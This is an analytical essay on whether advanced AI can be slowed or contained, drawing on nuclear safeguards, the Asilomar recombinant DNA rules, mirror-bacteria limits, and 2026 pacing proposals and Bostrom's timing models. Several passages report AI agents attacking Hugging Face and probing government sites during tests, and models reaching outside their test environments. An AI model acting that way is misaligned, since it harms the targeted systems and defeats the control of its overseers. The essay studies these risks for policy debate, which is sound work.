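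Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. IAEA inspectors had been working in Iran almost daily, but Iran then shut them out of the bombed facilities. A second war began in February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the agency still could not locate the 60% uranium or another 8,600 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack.

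Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station in September. The power station is the visible, inspected part of the programme. The dispute is over the uranium Iran has enriched, which it could have done without if it had been willing to buy all its fuel. Inspection let the world know almost to the kilogram how much uranium Iran had, but it gave no one the power to make Iran stop. The attacks damaged the plants and ended the inspections.

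### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By 1973 biologists could cut a gene out of one organism and insert it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. This could provide cheap supplies of human proteins such as insulin. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues pointed out that the virus caused tumours in rodents and that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

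In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that did not naturally have them. The other inserted DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that might cause cancer. No law required anyone to comply, but there is no good evidence that any laboratory openly defied the request.

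About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. They replaced it with a system in which riskier experiments needed stronger containment. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines based on the same principle.

*Physical containment* had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed facility with airlocks. *Biological containment* used bacteria that scientists had weakened so that they could not live outside the laboratory. One standard required that no more than one in 100 million bacteria could maintain the inserted DNA under natural conditions. If an accident released a million such bacteria, the chance that even one would maintain it was at most about 1%. The two kinds reinforced each other, because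 safety after a spill did not depend on the laboratory's walls alone. The guidelines still banned a few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous germs.

### What the caution cost, and why people accepted it

The moratorium lasted seven months. A high estimate of the delay is 23 months, the time from Berg's letter to the NIH guidelines, although most research continued during that period. The guidelines also slowed some work until the NIH began relaxing them in the late 1970s.

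Human insulin illustrates what the delay meant for patients. Genentech produced it in bacteria in 1978, and the FDA approved it in October 1982. Genentech used an artificial copy of the gene, which the guidelines treated more leniently than natural human DNA. A rival Harvard team had to take its experiment to a high-security military laboratory in England, where contamination ruined it. If the drug was held up for the full 23 months, patients could otherwise have had it in late 1980. In the meantime, nearly all of them could use insulin from pigs or cows.

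With growth hormone, a similar delay could be more serious. Until 1985, doctors gave children hormone taken from the glands of corpses, and some batches carried a fatal brain disease. Hormone made by bacteria reached the American market that October. If it had arrived up to two years earlier, it could have spared some children from infection, though most recipients never became ill. The harm caused by caution depended on how good the existing treatment was as well as on the length of the delay.

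Several circumstances made the caution easy to accept. Few laboratories could do the work, and many depended on NIH money. Commercial pressure was weak because Genentech was founded only two months before the guidelines appeared. The rules also allowed most research to continue, and officials loosened them as evidence accumulated. The risks proved smaller than feared, and no one has traced an epidemic to this research.

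That last fact makes Asilomar weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. It shows that scientists can agree on limits and later relax them without losing much, but not that the limits prevented a disaster, because there may have been none to prevent. If early experiments had revealed a serious danger in a very profitable product, keeping the agreement would have been much harder.

The agreement also did nothing about people who wanted to cause harm. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but soon expanded a huge secret weapons programme. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make plague and anthrax bacteria resistant to antibiotics, one of the kinds of experiment Berg's letter had asked researchers to stop. Western governments learned the full extent of the programme only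 after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspectors, and a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

The containment rules separated the medical benefits of recombinant DNA from the risk of accidents, but not from the risk of misuse. Soviet scientists needed only the published techniques and their own laboratories to misuse the technology.

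### Giving up mirror bacteria but keeping mirror molecules

Biologists are now trying to set a limit on a dangerous organism, the *mirror bacterium*, before it exists. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves, but life mainly uses one form of each. Proteins, for example, contain left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

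In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that a mirror bacterium could cause a catastrophe. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect this one. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants. Nobody knows whether it would find enough food outside a laboratory, but some nutrients have no left or right form, and it could use those as well as any other bacterium could. Several of the scientists had worked towards mirror life before concluding that nobody should create it.

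They want to keep research on mirror molecules, which can make good medicines because the body's enzymes don't easily break them down. Etelcalcetide, a drug for a hormone disorder in kidney patients, consists mostly of mirror-image amino acids and has been sold in the United States since 2017. Chemists make it without any living mirror organism. Society would mainly give up a cheaper way to produce large mirror molecules.

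Deciding which intermediate steps to allow is difficult. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that would assemble mirror proteins, could make valuable drugs much faster than chemists can. It would also give researchers one of the parts of a mirror cell that are hardest to make. Some scientists therefore want to stop before building one, while others think this would give up too much useful research to avoid a distant risk.

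As of 2026, nobody had reported making a mirror cell, and scientists writing in Science thought it was at least ten years away. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium that year. No treaty specifically forbids the research, so restraint still depends mainly on scientists and the organisations that fund them.

The prospects for an agreement on mirror bacteria are better than they were for one on nuclear weapons. No company sells mirror bacteria, no army has them, and making one would take rare skills and a great deal of money, whereas the AI-designed phages needed only an ordinary laboratory once the designs existed. But a mirror bacterium that escaped could copy itself, so the agreement would have to hold everywhere, and one failure could be irreversible.

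### Which conditions hold for AI

Five conditions made separation easier in these cases. The table compares them with the most capable AI systems.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A material that people can control | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Weak: bacteria and DNA are easy to copy | Chips, but not published or stolen weights |
| A facility that outsiders can see | Reactors, but small enrichment plants can be hidden | Weak: the work fits in an ordinary laboratory | Large data centres, but not what they are computing |
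| A good substitute | Imported fuel, or other kinds of power station | Animal insulin for most patients | Specialised AI in some fields |
| Few actors | Few suppliers of reactors and fuel | Few skilled laboratories | Few companies lead, but others follow within months |
| Caution that people can reverse | Yes | Yes, and officials relaxed the rules | A pause is reversible, but publishing weights is not |

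Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, and Aguirre's proposed limits on computing power depend on the small number of companies that make chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling.

The comparison with nuclear material becomes much weaker after a model is trained, because a thief can copy all of its weights and leave the owner's copy in place. A country that loses a tenth of its plutonium can discover the theft by weighing what remains, and the thief has only that tenth. Someone who copies a model needs chips to run it, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

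Safeguards on open-weight models resemble denaturing, since they spoil a model for dangerous uses while leaving it useful for others. The Manhattan Project scientists thought undoing denaturing would take one to three years and a large industrial plant, but the retraining used against the small filtered language models could be done on one chip in about nine hours. A larger model would take longer, but the attacker would not need to build anything visible by satellite.

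Uranium is also easier to check, because inspectors can test a sample to see whether it contains 4% or 60% uranium-235. No similar test shows whether a data centre is training a model to design medicines or to break into computers, and with general AI it may be doing both. An inspector would have to examine the training and test the finished model. The 1946 committee advised that an agency has to do its own research to recognise a danger it has not seen before, and this applies to AI as well.

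A closer parallel to the imported reactor fuel is a model that customers can use only on its developer's computers, which gives them the benefit without the weights. Judging by the nuclear record, this arrangement can work for years, but some customers will resist it. Countries that distrust foreign suppliers want their own enrichment plants, and the American government's order in June 2026, which cut off the European Union's cybersecurity agency from Mythos, gave other governments a similar reason to want their own model.

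Competition is stronger in AI than it was in either earlier case. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, while open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by less than a year at cyber tasks. Companies already earn large sums from general AI, whereas biologists had no products to withdraw in 1974 and have no mirror bacteria to sell today.

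Timing also mattered. Summerscales quotes the historian Nic Lewis asking, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" By September 1945 Stalin's crash programme had already begun. Berg and his colleagues acted within about a year of the first successful experiments, and the opponents of mirror life are acting perhaps a decade before anyone could create it. The AI companies that paused some of their work in 2026 had already built and sold powerful agents.

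None of these precedents involved a technology that might work against its own containment. Uranium and weakened bacteria do not search for flaws in the barriers around them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did find such flaws, so inspecting chips and limiting who owns a model would not be enough to prevent loss of control.

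## The 2026 proposals to slow the frontier, and what delay would cost

If AI development slowed, companies would still build powerful general AI, but researchers would have longer to make each new model safe. People would also wait longer for whatever cures and wealth the later models could provide.

### What the companies proposed and paused

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, supported the same cause that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' abilities. He still thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he has personal reasons to want that soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago.

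The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that misbehaved similarly could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities.

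He wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He also supports restricting chip sales to China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei says the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. He compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria.

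The companies had already paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause in training its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*.

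These pauses affected training and testing far more than sales. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in September, and Anthropic released another in November. By 1 December AISI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests the September pause did not delay new models for long.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies need to pace frontier development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). His example shows that a company can hold back one product without an agreement among companies, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry that the whole industry is moving faster than safety research.

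President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay that makes the proposal more specific. It sets out principles for legislation and announces an experiment at Anthropic. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

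Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even on his optimistic assumption that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, the waits would add up to 12 weeks, far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped in September to gain.

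Amodei describes the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, instead wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about negotiating an international slowdown.

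### Bostrom's argument for a short, late pause

Bostrom gives the most detailed calculation of how long to wait. He compares the decision to that of a heart patient who could wait for a better surgeon but might die in the meantime. His simplest model allows no waiting and gives a risk cutoff of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

His next model lets the launch wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research saves more people than die during that year. His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

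(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

*m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research makes no progress, *r* is zero and the formula again gives 97%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. Society should then wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

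Bostrom's later models distinguish between building superintelligence and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system exists, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, and then much more slowly. Across his eight scenarios, the best pause before release ranges from nothing to 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20%, and from about four months to 4.1 years if it starts at 50%. His advice, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is in many cases to build the system quickly so that this period of faster research starts sooner, and then to pause before releasing it.

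Anthropic's wait looks small even by this standard. If research reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year, 14 days of research would lower a 20% risk to 19.1%. Pausing for both fast periods, 1.3 years in all, would lower it to about 10%.

Bostrom and Amodei agree that safety researchers learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones. But Bostrom's model counts the danger only at launch, and so treats a finished system as harmless while researchers study it. OpenAI's agents, however, attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a system can escape from its developer's computers, the pause after building it is dangerous too, and there is less reason to hurry to reach that stage.

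### How other medicine changes the best date

If specialised AI or ordinary research improved medicine, waiting would do less harm. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to life expectancies longer than his 40 years, assuming that the risk falls by 10% a year and that the better medicine is available from the start.

| Remaining life expectancy without superintelligence | Risk cutoff for launching now or never | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
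|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 97.1% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 60 years | 95.7% | 4 years | 13 years |
| 100 years | 92.9% | 9 years | 17 years |
| 700 years | 50% | 32 years | 41 years |

An extra 20 years of life barely changes the cutoff, but it makes the optimal delay six times as long when the initial risk is 20%. The cutoff is therefore a poor measure of how much the argument depends on AI's benefits and risks coming as one package. Even fairly modest medical progress from safer sources could justify years of additional safety research.

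Bostrom accepts the general point. He writes that the best launch date "could be pushed out considerably" if a medical breakthrough arrived, especially one against ageing, and that specialised AI could produce it. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now.

Bostrom doubts that specialised AI will produce a medical breakthrough quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. He thinks it is more likely to raise death rates at first, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. One commenter on the paper objected that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research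 on ageing, and called this another reason to pause as late as possible, but he gave no probability. Specialised AI has not yet measurably lowered death rates, so neither side has much evidence.

### Objections about whose interests count

Bostrom considers only how long and how well people alive today would live. Häggström replies that many people, himself included, also care about future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom's paper leaves out.

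Jan Kulveit made a related objection on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom discussed the paper with readers. He wrote that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides when to operate and the patient's wishes play no part. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the trade-offs. He added that he does not endorse this perspective as the whole of morality. He also thinks people's concern for their children favours waiting, while their concern for their parents favours haste, so the two roughly cancel out.

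Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments care much more about their present citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future. Government budgets are evidence for this, but a government can spend little on the distant future and still regard extinction as far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

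A reader calculated how much a little concern for humanity's future lengthens the best wait before launch. Suppose people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to 6%. The same reader found an error in Bostrom's published table for a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year. The best wait in that case is about 31 years rather than 14.

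Readers also pointed out that Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97% chance of extinction as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching at a risk below 97% would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include considerations that this one omits.

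### What a year of delay would cost

Each day 170,000 people die, or about 62 million a year, but a death is attributable to delay only if general AI would have prevented it and existing tools would not.

Most of the loss from a delay would also come later. A drug that general AI discovered this year would still need years of trials, so delaying the AI by a year would have little effect on this year's deaths. But the delay would push every later improvement back by a year, so once general AI had transformed medicine, the total loss would be roughly one year of its full benefit.

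Suppose that medicine based on general AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths in a given year, and that specialised AI and ordinary research would have prevented 20% by then anyway. A year's delay would then result in the other 30%, which is about 19 million deaths, or roughly 0.23% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, and treating all deaths as equally bad, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.23 percentage points. If general AI would have prevented every death, and other research none, the delay would have to lower the chance by about 0.76 points.

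If the risk were 10%, a year of research that cut it by a tenth would lower it by one percentage point and easily pass this test. If the risk were 1%, the same research would lower it by only 0.1 points and fail. People who disagree about delay may therefore agree on the value of a life and differ only about how dangerous AI is.

Bostrom's timing models overstate the harm of short delays. They assume everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. Only about 0.76% of people die each year, because most are young or middle-aged. In his basic model, where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait would rise from eight months to roughly ten years if the death rate stayed below 1%. The correction makes less difference in models where safety progress soon slows, because a long wait achieves little in them.

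Some advocates of slower AI accept that people may die because of the delay, including their own elderly relatives. They acknowledge that if AI could do everything medical researchers do, hundreds of millions of copies could join the tens of thousands of people now working on cures. They still favor delay because a late cure would help everyone who comes after it, whereas extinction would be permanent.

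### What people would keep during a slowdown

The proposals would delay better models but not withdraw the ones people already use, which many companies have barely begun to adopt. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) cites a Census survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Larger companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as the year before.

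These figures are consistent with growth without new models, as companies reorganise their work and train their staff. But they may also mean that current models aren't good enough for many jobs, in which case a slowdown would forgo more growth.

Specialised systems could also keep improving during a slowdown. Hospitals could introduce mammogram readers, and results from the rentosertib trial would still be due in 2029. With better safeguards, companies could offer benefits they now withhold, such as Claude Fable's help with professional biology research. The main loss would be the benefits that only more capable general models could provide, including very fast growth. At typical values in Jones's model, such growth justifies accepting little extinction risk.

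Economic theory also offers a reason to adopt even existing AI gradually. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might cause harm that people can't fully undo. Society learns more about the danger over time. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as people become more confident that it is safe.

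Suppose a new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that if it is, there is a 50% chance each year that the danger becomes apparent. The chance that it is dangerous falls to 11% after one year with no sign of danger, 6% after two, and 3% after three. In this simplified example, each industry adopts the technology once a year's gain exceeds a year's expected damage.

| Damage if something goes wrong, compared with a year's gain | When the industry should adopt |
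|---|---|
| 5 times | Immediately |
| 20 times | After two quiet years |
| 50 times | After three quiet years |

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technological progress can be a reason for slower adoption. If a more productive technology can also do proportionally more damage, rapid improvement increases the potential damage before people know whether the technology is safe. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage.

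The argument is strongest for dangers that first appear on a small scale, as in the Hugging Face attack. Years without incident are weaker evidence of safety from an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control, or from a weapon that nobody has tried to build yet. Gradual adoption also doesn't slow research. A company could sell its models cautiously while using them internally to build much more dangerous ones, which is why Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to research rather than sales.

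### How a delay could fail

A company that slows down alone can wait only until its rivals catch up. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months. Such a pause is attractive because it ends by itself, without a new regulator or a treaty, but it is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. If American companies slowed down together, they could pause for as long as their lead over China lasts. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than that lead, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. The two governments agreed in September to begin talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, but inspections and limits would take much more negotiation.

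Some countries might cheat on a deal to slow AI, and others might go to war over suspected cheating. If the rules exempted national security, research could move from companies to armies, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Bostrom also fears that a strong worldwide ban might become permanent, because no country would be outside it to show what AI can do.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic tries to set an example on safety but pushes other companies to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. Amodei answers that employees and customers reward responsible companies, and that competitors then copy their practices.

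Hardware could accumulate during a pause. If the supply of AI chips doubled every year, a company that resumed training after two years could immediately use four times as much computing power as before. Without the pause, it would have built intermediate models and learned from their mistakes. A slowdown that still allows regular, smaller steps reduces this problem. Limiting chip production would reduce it further, but would also leave less computing power for running the models people already use.

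Finally, delay helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts below 97% and safety research makes no progress, waiting only adds deaths. Amodei's outside evaluators could check whether a company had moved staff and computing power to safety research, and could repeat the same tests over time. Anthropic's Mythos models became much less likely to reach outside their test environment between June and November. If the tests are reliable, this suggests that progress can be quick, but Anthropic achieved it while releasing new models every two or three months. To show that a slowdown helps, evaluators would have to find that dangerous behaviour declines more from one model to the next when companies take longer between releases.
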